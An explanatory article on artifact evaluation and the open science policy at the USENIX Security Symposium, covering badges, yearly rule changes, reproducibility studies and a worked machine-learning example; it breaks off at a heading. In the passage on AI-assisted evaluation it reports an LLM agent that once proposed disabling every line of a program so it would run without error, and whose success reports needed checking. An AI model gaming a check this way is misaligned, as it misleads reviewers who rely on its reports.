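# Artifact evaluation and the open science policy at the USENIX Security Symposium, and what they mean for machine-learning papers

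## How does USENIX Security check the code and data behind a paper?

The USENIX Security Symposium is an annual academic conference on the security and privacy of computer systems and networks, organized by USENIX, an association for people who research and build computing systems. Security researchers commonly rank it among the four leading venues in their field, with ACM CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS. USENIX (2024) reported 2,176 valid submissions and 417 published papers for the 2024 edition. Machine learning is an established part of the program, and the topics listed for 2026 include data poisoning (planting bad examples in the data a model learns from), prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a language model will process) and model stealing. A program committee decides which submissions to accept. Since 2020, a second group of volunteers, the artifact evaluation committee, has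 examined the material behind accepted papers.

An artifact is anything beyond the paper's text that supports its findings. In its 2026 call, USENIX includes software, hardware, evaluation data, raw survey results, models, test suites, benchmarks, and proofs that a computer can check. The committee does not accept proofs on paper because, as USENIX explained in 2021, its members lack the time and often the expertise to review them.

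A paper's text often gives other researchers too little information to test a result. The main body can be at most 13 pages long, and a machine-learning experiment depends on many small choices that don't fit there or that the authors never think to mention. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 744 machine-learning papers published at the four leading conferences between 2013 and 2022. They looked for, among other things, hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers fix before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network. They found none in 267 of the papers and only some in another 165. A reader who rebuilds such an experiment has to guess the missing settings, and can't tell whether a different result comes from an error in the paper or from a wrong guess.

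USENIX gave another reason for evaluating artifacts. It wrote in 2021 that authors "sometimes take liberties" in describing the state of their artifacts, and would temper their claims if they expected someone to check.

### Reproducing and replicating

Reproducing a result means getting it again from the authors' own code and data, while replicating it means testing the finding with new code, new data or both.

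Bollinger and colleagues wrote a paper on automating cookie consent, the choice of which tracking files a website may store in a visitor's browser. They published their training code and trained models, and Olszewski and colleagues reproduced the paper's results with less than ten minutes of work. A replication would instead require collecting cookies from other websites, writing a new classifier and checking whether it did as well.

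Replication is harder, and its outcome is harder to interpret. A failed attempt does not show that the original finding was false, since the new data or code may be at fault, and one success does not settle whether it was true. Still, a paper's text alone is often enough to replicate its results. Olszewski and colleagues cite a study by Raff, who wrote his own code from the descriptions in 255 machine-learning papers and could replicate the results 62% of the time.

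ACM, the largest society of computing researchers, swapped its definitions of "reproduction" and "replication" in 2020 to match the rest of science, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records. On ACM badges from before mid-May of that year, each word therefore has the meaning now given to the other. USENIX uses the current definitions, and its artifact evaluation deals only with reproduction. It handled replication separately, by inviting papers that "verify, refute, or refine" earlier results. USENIX still invited such papers in 2026 but has dropped the category for the 2027 edition.

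### The evaluation, step by step

Artifact evaluation begins after the program committee has accepted a paper, at least conditionally. In the early years, USENIX described this order as a "wall of separation", meaning that a crash in the code could not lead to a paper's rejection. Since the 2025 symposium, authors have had to pass an initial check before the final paper is due. This check confirms that their artifacts are public, while later checks on whether the artifacts work remain voluntary.

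Authors who want those checks can ask the committee to judge whether the artifacts function, whether they reproduce the paper's results, or both. USENIX's *Submission instructions* for 2026 suggest sending plain source code only if the software needs few other programs to run. Otherwise, authors should send a container, which bundles the software with everything it depends on, or give reviewers access to a machine where it already runs. Artifacts designed to do damage, such as some attack code, need a prominent warning so that reviewers can take precautions before installing anything.

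Authors submit the package with an artifact appendix, a guide of about three pages for the reviewers. It lists the hardware and software the artifact needs and the paper's major claims, and explains how to reproduce each claim. Reviewers have only a few weeks, so they will mostly test the claims listed there.

At least two committee members evaluate each artifact. They read the paper, install the artifact and try to run it. In its *Call for AEC Members* for 2025, USENIX expected each member to handle about two artifacts per submission cycle. Many members are doctoral students or early-career researchers. USENIX prefers junior members, and argued in 2022 that good graduate students often cope better than established researchers with the variety of systems submitted.

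Something usually breaks, and reviewers then message the authors anonymously through the submission site. The authors reply, fix the artifact and ask the reviewers to try again. For 2026, USENIX set aside about four weeks for this. In 2023, the 127 committee members wrote close to 350 reviews and more than 2,750 comments, or about eight comments per review, according to USENIX (2023). Much of the committee's work is helping authors fix their artifacts. A badge applies to the repaired artifact, which is what later users care about, but it is a poor guide to how carefully the authors first prepared their code.

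When the discussion closes, the reviewers deliberate and write up their view on each badge. Authors get about a week to act on the last suggestions, and then deposit the final artifact in a permanent archive. In the first cycle for 2026, paper acceptance was on December 4, 2025, artifact submission was on January 29, and the artifact decision was on March 11.

Paper review at the conference is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Artifact evaluation is single-blind. Only the reviewers are anonymous, and in its first call USENIX told authors not to "waste your time" hiding their names. There are probably two reasons for the difference. Double-blind review keeps an author's reputation from influencing whether a paper is accepted, and the program committee has already made that decision by the time artifacts are evaluated. Code is also hard to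 anonymize. In its instructions for 2027, USENIX warns that usernames, organization names and a program's change history can all reveal who wrote it.

Reviewers still need to be anonymous to authors, whose work they may fail. The 2020 call therefore asked authors not to use tracking software on the pages that hosted their artifacts or, if they couldn't avoid it, not to look at the visitor data.

### What each badge certifies

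A badge is a mark that the committee awards to a paper, and there are three. Authors can hold one without the others.

To award the Artifacts Available badge, the committee must judge that anyone can retrieve the artifacts "permanently and publicly". The 2025 criteria, in USENIX's *Badges*, don't also require "functionality, correctness, or documentation", so a program that doesn't run or a dataset with unexplained columns can pass.

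The Artifacts Functional badge has three requirements. The documentation must be good enough for readers of the paper to use the artifact. The artifact must include all the key components that the paper describes. It must also come with the scripts and data for the experiments, and the software must run. None of these requires the output to match the paper. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that reviewers for the equivalent ACM badges establish that the code can produce results, but not that it produced the published numbers.

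Results Reproduced partly meets that objection. It requires the committee to obtain the paper's main results itself, using the artifacts. The results must be "within an allowed tolerance" and still support the main claims, but they need not be identical. This tolerance is almost essential for machine learning, because training usually involves randomness, so two runs of the same code can produce slightly different models.

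USENIX gives no figure for the tolerance, so Olszewski and colleagues chose their own for their study, 5% of the published value. Suppose a paper reports that a detector catches 95% of attacks and the reviewer gets 91%. The reviewer's result still supports a claim that the detector works well, but not a claim that it beats an older method that catches 93%. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) finds the same gap at software-engineering conferences, where the criteria define each badge but not how to verify it, so reviewers fall back on personal experience.

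A more serious limit is that bad code that leads to a false claim will lead to it again when someone else runs it, as Olszewski and colleagues note. Suppose some of a malware detector's test files slip into its training data. Its measured accuracy will be too high because it has already seen those files, and every reviewer who runs the same code on the same data will get the same inflated number. The paper would still meet the requirements for its badge. Only a close reading of the code, or a replication on other data, would be likely to expose the mistake.

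The badge also doesn't guarantee that a reader could repeat the committee's check. Authors who cannot publish their material may still show it to the committee and apply for Artifacts Functional and Results Reproduced. Olszewski and colleagues found two papers from 2022 whose authors had done this with sensitive user data. The three tests also don't cover whether an artifact is safe. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) argues that evaluation has focused on whether artifacts are reproducible and usable, and has neglected their security risks.

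### The voluntary years, 2020 to 2024

Software engineers piloted artifact evaluation at one of their conferences in 2011, and USENIX Security adopted it as an option for its 2020 symposium. Authors in the first round received their acceptances on August 19, 2019. They had two days to register an artifact and five more to finish it, and reviewers then had about two weeks to ask questions.

In 2020 and 2021, USENIX Security awarded a single badge, "Artifact Evaluated". The only test in the 2021 rules was that the artifact "conform to the expectations set by the paper". The organizers had aimed for two reviewers in 2020, but one could be enough in 2021. USENIX already hoped that artifact assessments would one day inform the decision to accept a paper, but it called that a "radical shift" and preferred to move gradually.

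In those years, authors could take part without releasing anything. The 2020 call let authors with proprietary data submit a screen recording of their tool at work, so that not even the committee had to receive the data. Under the 2021 rules, submitting an artifact gave no "tacit permission" to make it public. Committee members could not publicize any part of it or keep a copy afterwards, and authors did not have to publish it later. USENIX could therefore invite authors to include models, data files and proprietary programs. The 2022 call added exploits under embargo, which are working attacks that their authors were not yet ready to disclose. Under the 2026 call, committee members must still keep artifacts confidential and retain no copies.

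USENIX Security introduced its three current badges in 2022, along with a rule that each artifact get at least two reviewers and three weeks of discussion. To allow time for this, USENIX moved the evaluation past the deadline for final papers. The badges then came too late to appear on the published papers, so USENIX put them on the conference website and in separate proceedings, together with the artifact appendices. By 2023 the discussion could last up to five weeks. 2024 was the last year in which the whole process was voluntary, and USENIX still kept it separate from paper review.

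Throughout these three years of separate badges, authors could earn Artifacts Available with a copy on GitHub, the website where most programmers keep and share code. This suited existing practice in machine learning, where 95% of the artifacts that Olszewski and colleagues could find were on GitHub. But the owner of a GitHub project can change it at any time, so USENIX specified in 2022 that an author's link had to lead to one fixed version, through either a release tag or a commit hash, which identifies a saved state of the code. The criteria in USENIX's *Badges* for 2024 include the same rule.

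A fixed version identifies the code the reviewers saw, but the owner can still delete the whole project. In 2025, USENIX stopped accepting GitHub for this badge and began requiring an archive built for long-term storage, such as Zenodo, a publicly funded service that gives each deposit a permanent identifier.

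## What must authors release, and how does that apply to models and datasets?

The ban on GitHub was part of a larger change. For the 2025 edition, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) introduced an open science policy, under which authors share their artifacts by default and must justify anything they hold back. USENIX has rewritten the policy for each edition since, mainly changing when authors hand over their artifacts and who sees them first.

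| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Share by default, or justify | Share at submission, or justify | USENIX "encourages" release; authors must list artifacts or explain their absence |
| Artifacts due | After acceptance, before the final paper | With the paper | Three days after the paper, then frozen |
| Use in paper review | None required | Reviewers use them, through anonymous links | Same, plus confidential material where possible |
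| Acceptance depends on | Release of the promised artifacts | Continued public availability | Public availability of whatever can be public |

### How the rules changed

In the first year, authors submitted artifacts only after the program committee had decided on their papers. Authors in the first cycle submitted papers by September 4, 2024, were accepted on December 11, and had until January 16, 2025 to submit artifacts. In the paper, authors only had to state what they would release. At first this statement could share an extra page with the discussion of ethics. By the second cycle, USENIX required a separate section titled "Open science".

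The program committee therefore had to judge papers with only a promise that their artifacts would be released. For 2026, USENIX moved the artifact deadline to the day of submission so that reviewers could use the code and data while deciding on the paper. Authors supply them through anonymous links. An Open Science appendix of up to one page lists each artifact and explains how to access it. The chairs reject papers without this appendix before review.

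USENIX also tightened what authors must list. In 2025, the artifact evaluation committee checked that authors had made public everything they promised, so authors could pass more easily by promising less. The 2026 appendix must cover every artifact that reviewers need to evaluate the paper's contribution, including any the authors would not have chosen to offer.

For 2027, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) gives authors three extra days after the paper deadline to anonymize and upload their files. In the first cycle, papers were due on August 25, 2026 and artifacts on August 28. Authors can't change the paper or the links during those days. They can't update the artifacts afterwards, even to fix a bug, so every reviewer should see the same files.

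The 2027 call also covers material that authors cannot publish. The 2026 rules made acceptance depend on keeping "any artifacts provided at submission time" publicly available. Read literally, this gave authors a reason to withhold a confidential dataset from reviewers, because they would have to publish anything they submitted. USENIX now asks authors to submit such material if at all possible and to note in the appendix what will stay private. Only the program committee members assigned to the paper may see the private material.

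The 2027 wording is softer in one respect. In 2026 authors "are required to openly share" their artifacts, whereas for 2027 USENIX says it will "encourage all authors to release" them, as far as data confidentiality and "industry protections" allow. The difference may be small in practice, because the Open Science appendix is still mandatory and acceptance still depends on releasing every submitted artifact that can be public. USENIX also lists an Open Science and Compliance Chair among the 2027 organizers.

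But that condition applies only to submitted artifacts. Authors who leave out code they could have published must explain why, and the preliminary call does not specify who judges the explanation or what happens if it is poor. In 2026, USENIX put those details in a separate Call for Artifacts, so the preliminary call may not contain all the 2027 rules.

That call, revised on July 7, 2026, appears to be the latest text for 2027, although the symposium's home page now links only to a "Call for Papers". It could still change before the second cycle's deadline on January 26, 2027. The previous edition's call, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), was revised on January 12, 2026, after the first cycle's acceptances.

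### Availability verification

USENIX requires a check that it calls "availability verification." In 2025, authors had about five weeks after acceptance to prepare for it. For 2026, USENIX cut this to one week, presumably because the artifacts already existed. Some papers are accepted on condition of small changes, which a reviewer called a shepherd oversees. For these papers, authors had to submit artifacts the day they learned the shepherd's decision, and USENIX warned them to plan for this.

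In 2026, authors send the committee the anonymous link from their original submission and a second link to the same material under their names in a permanent archive. The committee checks that everything they promised is public and permanently stored, that it corresponds to what they submitted for review, and that nothing supporting the paper's main contributions is missing. In the first cycle, authors got the result on January 13, two days before the final paper was due.

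USENIX recommends Zenodo, but also accepts FigShare, Dryad, Software Heritage and institutional archives. GitHub, GitLab and personal websites don't count. Authors can still work on GitHub during the optional checks that follow, as long as they put the finished artifact in an archive.

An archive such as Zenodo offers two permanent links, one to a specific version of the deposit and one that can lead to the latest. USENIX recommends the version-specific link to authors who want only the Artifacts Available badge, so that readers get the version the paper describes. Authors who will seek the other badges should use the link that can lead to the latest version, because they will probably repair the artifact after the paper is final. Readers who follow that link may therefore download newer code than was used to produce the published numbers, though the archive also keeps the older version.

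USENIX rescinds the acceptance of a paper that fails verification, even if the authors only missed the deadline. Its *Ethics and open science policy* sets "immediate rejection" as the penalty for authors who don't share their artifacts publicly and permanently. In 2025, USENIX also threatened to bar authors from future submission cycles for egregious violations, such as promising artifacts and then not releasing them.

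Authors could avoid verification in 2026 by checking a box at submission that reads "Artifact evaluation does not apply to this submission". The instructions don't define which papers qualify. A purely mathematical paper is the obvious case, but it must still include an Open Science appendix.

### What authors may withhold

The usual reasons for withholding an artifact are licenses, non-disclosure agreements and the privacy of the people studied. USENIX gave interview transcripts as an example in 2025. Authors may also withhold attack methods that could do harm before defenses are in place.

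Authors who withhold an artifact must give their reasons when they submit the paper. In 2026, reviewers judge those reasons, and authors who don't convince them must provide the artifact or have the paper rejected. Reviewers can also object during review, and if authors had to write a new open science section at that stage, USENIX requires the final paper to include it.

An exemption applies to a particular artifact, not the whole paper. If a company's license forbids the authors to publish a dataset, they must still publish the source code. USENIX has had this rule since 2025, and it matters for machine-learning papers because they often combine material the authors own with material they don't.

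For 2026, USENIX recommended restricted access for sensitive artifacts. The files are stored permanently in an archive such as Zenodo, but people must request access, and the authors decide whether to grant it. If only some artifacts are sensitive, authors may need two deposits, one restricted and one public. If they restrict anything that isn't sensitive, even after the evaluation, USENIX rescinds the paper's acceptance.

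Restricted access keeps the files from disappearing, but it doesn't guarantee that another researcher will get them. USENIX sets no criteria for granting access and no deadline for answering requests. An author who has changed jobs, or who would rather not help a competitor, can leave a request unanswered.

Non-disclosure agreements are harder to work around. In 2025, authors could not ask reviewers to sign the agreement too, because USENIX refused to consider any paper that came with a non-disclosure form. Under the 2027 call, such an agreement is an accepted reason to withhold the material even from reviewers.

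### A worked example of a machine-learning paper

None of these rules is specific to machine learning, so authors have to work out most of the details themselves. USENIX's separate guidance for machine-learning submissions covers which papers are in scope and how to describe the attacker, but does not mention artifacts. The open science policies for 2025 and 2026 listed "datasets, scripts, binaries, and source code" but not models, although the separate calls for artifacts included them. The 2027 policy is the first of the three to name models and benchmarks.

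In a hypothetical example, a team submits a paper on detecting online forum scams to the first cycle of the 2027 symposium. They scraped 200,000 public posts from a forum and labeled the scams. They then fine-tuned (further trained) an openly available language model on most of the posts to detect scams. For comparison, they sent the remaining posts to a commercial model through its API and saved its answers. The paper claims that the fine-tuned model catches more scams than the commercial one.

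#### The training code

The team wrote the code, so they have no ordinary reason to withhold it. They must remove usernames and the change history, share the code through an anonymous link by August 28, and make it public if the committee accepts the paper.

The rules require only enough code for reviewers to evaluate the core contributions. The team's claim is a comparison, so they should probably also release the code that queried and scored the commercial model. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, took this approach for a paper on extracting personal information with language models. Their artifact contains the code for the main experiments, separate code for the methods they compared against, and the software environment. Including the environment is useful because machine-learning code often breaks when a library it depends on changes.

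Reviewers also need a computer that can run the code. One artifact for a 2025 language-model paper needs 32 processor cores, 128 GB of memory and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Many universities have such machines, but a volunteer reviewer may not have several days' use of one. Authors can lend reviewers a machine during the optional checks after acceptance. This is riskier during paper review, because the address of a university's server could reveal who the authors are. The rules don't limit the computing power an artifact may need, so it would be sensible for authors to include a small test that runs on an ordinary machine.

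#### The fine-tuned model

The 2027 policy names models, and the paper's main claim is about this one. Could the team release only the code and data, and let others retrain the model? Liu, He and colleagues (2026) describe roughly this kind of artifact in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*, for a paper on attacks against language models. It contains source code, pre-processed datasets and evaluation scripts, which evaluators can use to retrain the paper's probes (classifiers used to detect signs of toxic content inside a language model). According to USENIX's *Results*, the paper earned the Artifacts Available and Artifacts Functional badges, but not Results Reproduced. Authors choose which badges to apply for, so reviewers may not have tried to reproduce the results.

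Retraining is a reasonable substitute when the trained part is small and the data is public. The invented team's model is large, and the team may be unable to publish its data. Outsiders would then have no way to check the claim without the model itself, so the case for releasing it is strong. A 2025 artifact on hidden backdoors in models offered its trained models for download to make verification easier.

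File size is the practical difficulty. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 14 GB. USENIX makes no special provision for large files, and the anonymizing service it recommends is for source code. Authors have to find a host that hides their names from reviewers and doesn't track reviewers' visits, and keep the file there until the shepherding deadline on December 15.

Authors could shrink the file by fine-tuning in a way that stores the changes separately from the original model. They would then publish only the changes and name the exact version of the original. The artifact would work only as long as someone else kept hosting that version. The rules don't specify whether a link to another organization's model counts as permanent storage. Archiving a copy is safer if the model's license permits it.

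#### The scraped dataset

The dataset raises both license and privacy problems. The forum's terms may forbid republishing its posts, and the posts may contain names and phone numbers, including those of scam victims. Either problem can justify withholding the text, but the team must explain why in the appendix and release the rest. The rest would probably include the collection program, the labels and a list of post addresses. Anyone could then try to rebuild the dataset, though some posts will have disappeared by then.

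In the 2027 call, USENIX also asks the team to show reviewers the full dataset if possible. It promises to keep the data confidential, but that promise doesn't give the team a legal right to share the posts. If the forum's terms or data protection law prevent sharing, the team has to say so.

Restricted access addresses the privacy problem better than the license problem. The team can vet each person who asks for the posts, which lowers the risk to the people in them. But if the license forbids sharing copies with anyone, the team can't share them with approved researchers either.

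The team could also argue that its model is as sensitive as the posts and belongs in the restricted deposit, because language models can memorize parts of their training text. A paper at the 2026 symposium covers membership inference against fine-tuned language models, an attack that tests whether a particular text was in the training data. USENIX does not address the team's argument, so reviewers would have to decide whether the risk is real or the team would just prefer to withhold the model.

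#### The commercial model's logs

The team cannot release the commercial model because they never had a copy, and the rules don't mention hosted models. They do have the evaluation data, which includes the questions they sent, the answers they received, and the scripts that turned those answers into a score. Reviewers need all of this to evaluate the comparison, so the general rule appears to cover it. The team should also record the exact model version, the settings and the dates.

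Every question in the logs quotes a forum post, so publishing the logs in full would also publish part of the dataset the team had just restricted. The team can replace each post with its number in the dataset and keep the complete logs in the restricted deposit. They should also remove the secret key that gave them access to the commercial model, which is easy to leave in a script.

A reader can recompute the commercial model's score from the saved answers, but can't confirm that the model produced them without querying it again, usually with a paid account. For example, an artifact deposited on Zenodo in June 2025 requires an OpenAI account to reproduce its results for one dated version of GPT-4o mini. The new answers may differ from the saved ones because language models usually generate text partly at random. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model. No archive that USENIX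 accepts can prevent that, and the team's logs would then be the only remaining record of how the model performed.

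## Have the rules made machine-learning security papers easier to reproduce?

The rules have probably made the code and data behind machine-learning security papers easier to find and less likely to disappear. It is less clear whether they have made the code more likely to work. No study appears to have rerun the code from a sample of machine-learning papers published since the open science policy took effect, so the best evidence on whether the code works predates the policy.

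### The baseline, 2013 to 2022

Olszewski and colleagues spent an estimated eight person-years on their study of 744 machine-learning papers. They looked for each paper's code in the paper, through a search engine and on the authors' websites, and found it for 298 papers, or 40%. They tried to run this code, allowing at most an hour per artifact for setup and debugging. If the authors had not supplied a trained model, the team trained one for up to ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it fell within their 5% tolerance.

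About 56% of the artifacts did not run. About 20% reproduced the published results, and 4% gave different ones. The rest ran but lacked something the team needed for a comparison, such as a data file or usable output. For example, one program meant to demonstrate a performance gain printed only "DONE!". About 8% of all 744 papers, including those without code, passed the whole test.

USENIX Security was close to the average. It accounted for 232 of the papers, and 92 of those had code. Of the 92 artifacts, 53 did not run and 21 gave the published results.

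These figures understate how much of the code worked when it was new. Some of it was nearly ten years old, and the most common obstacle was a software package that had since changed or disappeared. A researcher who needed a result would also probably spend days on it rather than an hour. The ten-hour limit was a particular problem for machine learning, because some models take months to train and only 17% of the artifacts included a trained model.

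The team also found that in about 36% of the papers, the authors had collected their own data and readers had no way to get it. Roughly 90% of those papers gave no reason, which the open science policy no longer allows.

Olszewski and colleagues then checked some of the badges that USENIX awarded in 2022. Their sample included 21 papers that had gone through artifact evaluation. Leaving out the two with sensitive user data, they agreed with the committee on 15 of 19. Most of the disagreements came from files that the committee could open but the public could not, or from packages that had since broken.

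The two figures, 15 out of 19 and 21 out of 92, aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. A paper with only the Artifacts Available badge could pass the recheck even if none of its results were reproduced. Authors who volunteered for evaluation also probably had better code already. The recheck is therefore stronger evidence that the committee's judgments were mostly sound than that the evaluation improved the code.

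### Did the committee make a difference?

Olszewski and colleagues tested whether authors became more likely to release code from 2020 on, when USENIX Security introduced its artifact evaluation committee. They compared the share of papers with code before and after that date, then shuffled the data 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a bigger difference. It did in 6.8% of the shuffles (p = 0.068), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the team concluded that there had been no significant change.

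That is weak evidence that the committee had no effect. The test appears to have compared seven yearly figures with three, and with so few data points it could easily have missed a real change. USENIX Security was also the only one of the four conferences with a committee in those years, and more than two-thirds of the papers came from the other three, where the rules had not changed, which would dilute any effect. Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because code sharing might have grown anyway.

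The study's significance test covered only availability, although *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* cites the study as finding no significant improvement in "artifact availability or functionality". Olszewski and colleagues noticed that artifacts submitted to the USENIX committee ran more often than the others, but they had too few to test the difference.

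A later study, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), offers a better comparison. It examined 2,009 papers from four smaller security conferences. Two of these, ACSAC and WiSec, had had artifact evaluation committees since 2017, and the other two had none. At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts were more likely to run than unevaluated ones, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval ranged from 18 points worse to 27 points better, so evaluation may have had no benefit there.

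The team attributes the difference mainly to how the two committees worked. ACSAC's reviewers spent a month corresponding with authors about whatever broke, while WiSec's reviewers tried the artifact and reported the outcome. USENIX's process is much closer to ACSAC's, which is a reason to expect it to help. Still, authors at both conferences chose whether to take part, so some of ACSAC's advantage may come from who volunteered.

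Of the 324 machine-learning papers in the same study, 36% had artifacts, and 39% of those artifacts ran. Both figures are slightly below those for the four leading conferences. ACSAC again did best, at 49%.

### Badges before and after the mandate

*ReproDB* is an open database of artifact evaluation results from 13 security and systems conferences. Its page on *USENIX Security* gives these counts for the years with three separate badges:

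| Year | Papers with badges | Available | Functional | Reproduced | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 114 | 107 | 98 | 65 | 57% |
| 2023 | 140 | 138 | 119 | 96 | 69% |
| 2024 | 142 | 142 | 126 | 99 | 70% |
| 2025 | 394 | 394 | 204 | 150 | 38% |
| 2026 (partial) | 149 | 149 | 51 | 44 | 30% |

In 2020 and 2021, when there was only one badge, 37 and 34 papers earned it.

In 2025, the first year of the mandate, the number of reproduced papers rose by half, but their share fell by almost half. Artifact evaluation had previously been voluntary, and most authors who entered wanted more than the first badge. The mandatory availability check brought in many papers whose authors did only what the policy required.

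Among papers with the Functional badge, the share that also earned the Reproduced badge changed little, from 79% in 2024 to 74% in 2025. At IEEE S&P, which encourages artifact evaluation, 37 of the 56 papers with available artifacts (66%) also had their results reproduced, according to the conference's 2026 results. That is close to the corresponding USENIX figure from the voluntary years.

The rise from 99 to 150 reproduced papers is more encouraging, because that badge was still optional. The policy may have caused much of the rise, since authors who have already cleaned up and archived their code have less work left to do for the optional checks. But the number of badges would also rise if USENIX accepted more papers, and ReproDB doesn't list how many it accepted.

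USENIX published 417 papers in 2024, so about a third earned a badge and just under a quarter had their results reproduced. Many of the other 275 papers may have code on GitHub that was never submitted for a badge. If USENIX published about as many papers in 2025, the 394 with badges would be nearly all of them.

The 2026 row is not yet comparable with the others because the count dates from April, and USENIX was not due to decide on the second cycle's badges until July 29, according to its call for artifacts.

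Machine-learning papers seem less likely than others to have their results reproduced. By a rough count of the titles in the 2026 results that USENIX had posted by June, about 40 of the 149 papers are on machine learning. About six of those (15%) have the Results Reproduced badge, compared with about 35% of the other papers. Most of the machine-learning papers have neither of the optional badges, which suggests that their authors didn't apply. The cost of the hardware may have deterred some of them. Machine-learning results may also be harder to reproduce, since three of the seven papers that earned Artifacts Functional but not Results Reproduced are on machine learning. These are small numbers from one cycle, and sorting papers by title is crude.

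### More evaluation or more sharing?

ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* page calls open-science mandates "the strongest lever" on participation in artifact evaluation, and cites USENIX Security's 2025 policy as an example. The timing supports this view. The number of USENIX Security papers with badges barely changed between 2023 and 2024, then nearly tripled. Participation was also rising elsewhere, but less abruptly. At NDSS, it went from 38 papers in 2024 to 63 in 2025 and 114 in 2026, according to *Security Conferences*.

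An increase in participation is unsurprising, though, once the check is compulsory. It matters more whether authors share anything they would otherwise have withheld.

In *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) built a tool that finds links to artifacts in the text of papers, and ran it on close to 9,000 papers published at the four leading security conferences since 2000. Artifact sharing grew steadily over the period, with large differences between subfields. Recent policy changes did not consistently increase sharing, but they coincided with a clear move to stable hosting services.

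Both findings can be true, because ReproDB counts papers that went through evaluation, while Vansteenhuyse and colleagues count papers that link to an artifact. Suppose a conference publishes 400 papers, and 300 link to code but only 140 apply for a badge. If all 300 must then go through evaluation under a new mandate, participation more than doubles, although no additional paper has shared its code. If the conference also stops accepting GitHub links, the code moves to permanent archives, the shift that Vansteenhuyse and colleagues observed.

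Their result also covers several policies at four conferences, and most of those policies were probably milder than USENIX's, so "not consistently" is compatible with a real increase at USENIX Security in 2025. Counting links also reveals little about how much was shared. An author who used to post half the code and now has to post all of it would count the same in both years.

So the mandate's best-supported effect is on where artifacts are stored, which matters because links break quickly. In their study of smaller conferences, Olszewski and colleagues found 56 dead links to code, more than half of them from the previous four years.

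Temporary links are even worse. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) covers 104 papers on using language models to confirm software vulnerabilities, and reports that 59 had a publicly accessible artifact on August 8, 2026. Two of the links, on a site that hosts anonymous code for peer review, expired before the researchers could download the files. USENIX Security's archive requirement guards against this.

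### How long a reproduced result stays reproducible

An archive preserves the files but not the software they depend on. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson, 2026) tested how much difference that makes, using 97 artifacts from two other security conferences, PETS and ACSAC. Some were from 2020 and some from a recent year, and a committee had already reproduced the results of every one. The researchers tried to get each artifact running within about an hour, using web searches and AI chatbots but without contacting its authors.

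*Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) reports successful reuse of 43 out of 97 artifacts. Of the rest, 12 had disappeared or lacked essential parts, 23 needed hardware or software that many researchers don't have, and 19 failed to run in time. Only 23 of the 43 were easy to reuse, meaning that they took less than ten minutes of active work. Three artifacts that had worked during the evaluation were unusable four months later.

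The artifacts came from two conferences other than USENIX Security and were not specifically about machine learning. The 23 that needed special resources are not evidence of decay, since they might work on the right machine. But the main causes of failure apply at least as much to machine learning, where libraries change often and experiments tend to need expensive graphics cards. The badge is best read as a record that the artifact worked on a particular date.

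In their position paper *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson argue that evaluation has made artifacts better and more available but has not yet led researchers to build on one another's work. They propose that other scientists keep updating the software after publication, while the original version stays in the archive. However, academic careers offer little reward for that maintenance.

### The committee's workload, and whether AI can reduce it

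The mandate also gave the committee much more to do. The 204 papers that earned Artifacts Functional in 2025 would have needed more than 400 reviews, on top of nearly 400 availability checks. In all of 2023, the committee did about 350 reviews. The conference has also grown, with 53% more submissions in 2024 than in 2023, the previous record year.

Reviewers spend much of their time installing software, which a language model might do for them. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) built an agent for this in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*. The agent gets the paper, the code and any instructions, and runs commands in an isolated container. It reads each error message and tries something else until the program runs or it has nothing left to try. A human expert then receives the container or a log of what went wrong.

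The team tried the agent on 311 artifacts from Olszewski and colleagues' dataset. People had run 82 of these by following the authors' instructions, and the agent got 23 of those 82 (28%) working. It also reported success on 46 artifacts that the dataset lists as not running. Some of those may be genuine repairs, but the agent's reports need checking, because during development it once proposed disabling every line of a program so that the program would finish without an error.

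Heye and colleagues also report that their combined system was right 72% of the time when predicting whether each of 126 artifacts would run. About 74% of those artifacts did not run, so assuming that every one was broken would have been slightly more accurate. An earlier stage, which screens papers by their text, rejected only six of 130 papers, and three of those six had working code.

The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Current models are far better at this kind of task, so 28% probably understates what an agent could do for the committee today. But installing the software is easier than deciding whether a slightly different number supports the paper's claim, which Heye and colleagues leave to the human reviewer.

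Confidentiality is another obstacle, because committee members are not allowed to share artifacts and the strongest models run on other companies' servers. Heye and colleagues suggest developing models that reviewers can run on their own machines. The problem is smaller than it used to be at USENIX Security, because most artifacts are already public when the optional checks begin, so a reviewer could give them to a commercial model without revealing anything. Reviewers would still have to install restricted artifacts by hand or with a local model.

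## Should authors release code that can be used for attacks?

USENIX does not require authors to publish all their attack code. Under the 2026 open science policy, authors could withhold a method to keep it from "being used adversarially before defenses are deployed". In its call for artifacts, USENIX gave zero-day exploits as an example, which are working attacks on software flaws that the maker has not yet fixed. For 2027, USENIX shortened the reason to "adversarial risk". The new wording doesn't mention defenses, so authors can probably cite this reason even when a defense is already in use.

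Authors who couldn't convince the 2026 reviewers that their attack code should be withheld had to submit it or forgo publication, as with any other artifact. This is an uncomfortable choice for authors who believe their code is dangerous, though restricted access is a compromise if the reviewers accept it.

Authors who only need time can ask for an embargo on the paper itself. Final papers from the first cycle of 2026 were due on January 15, and USENIX held embargoed papers until the symposium opened on August 12. That gave software makers almost seven more months to prepare a fix.

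### The ethics rules

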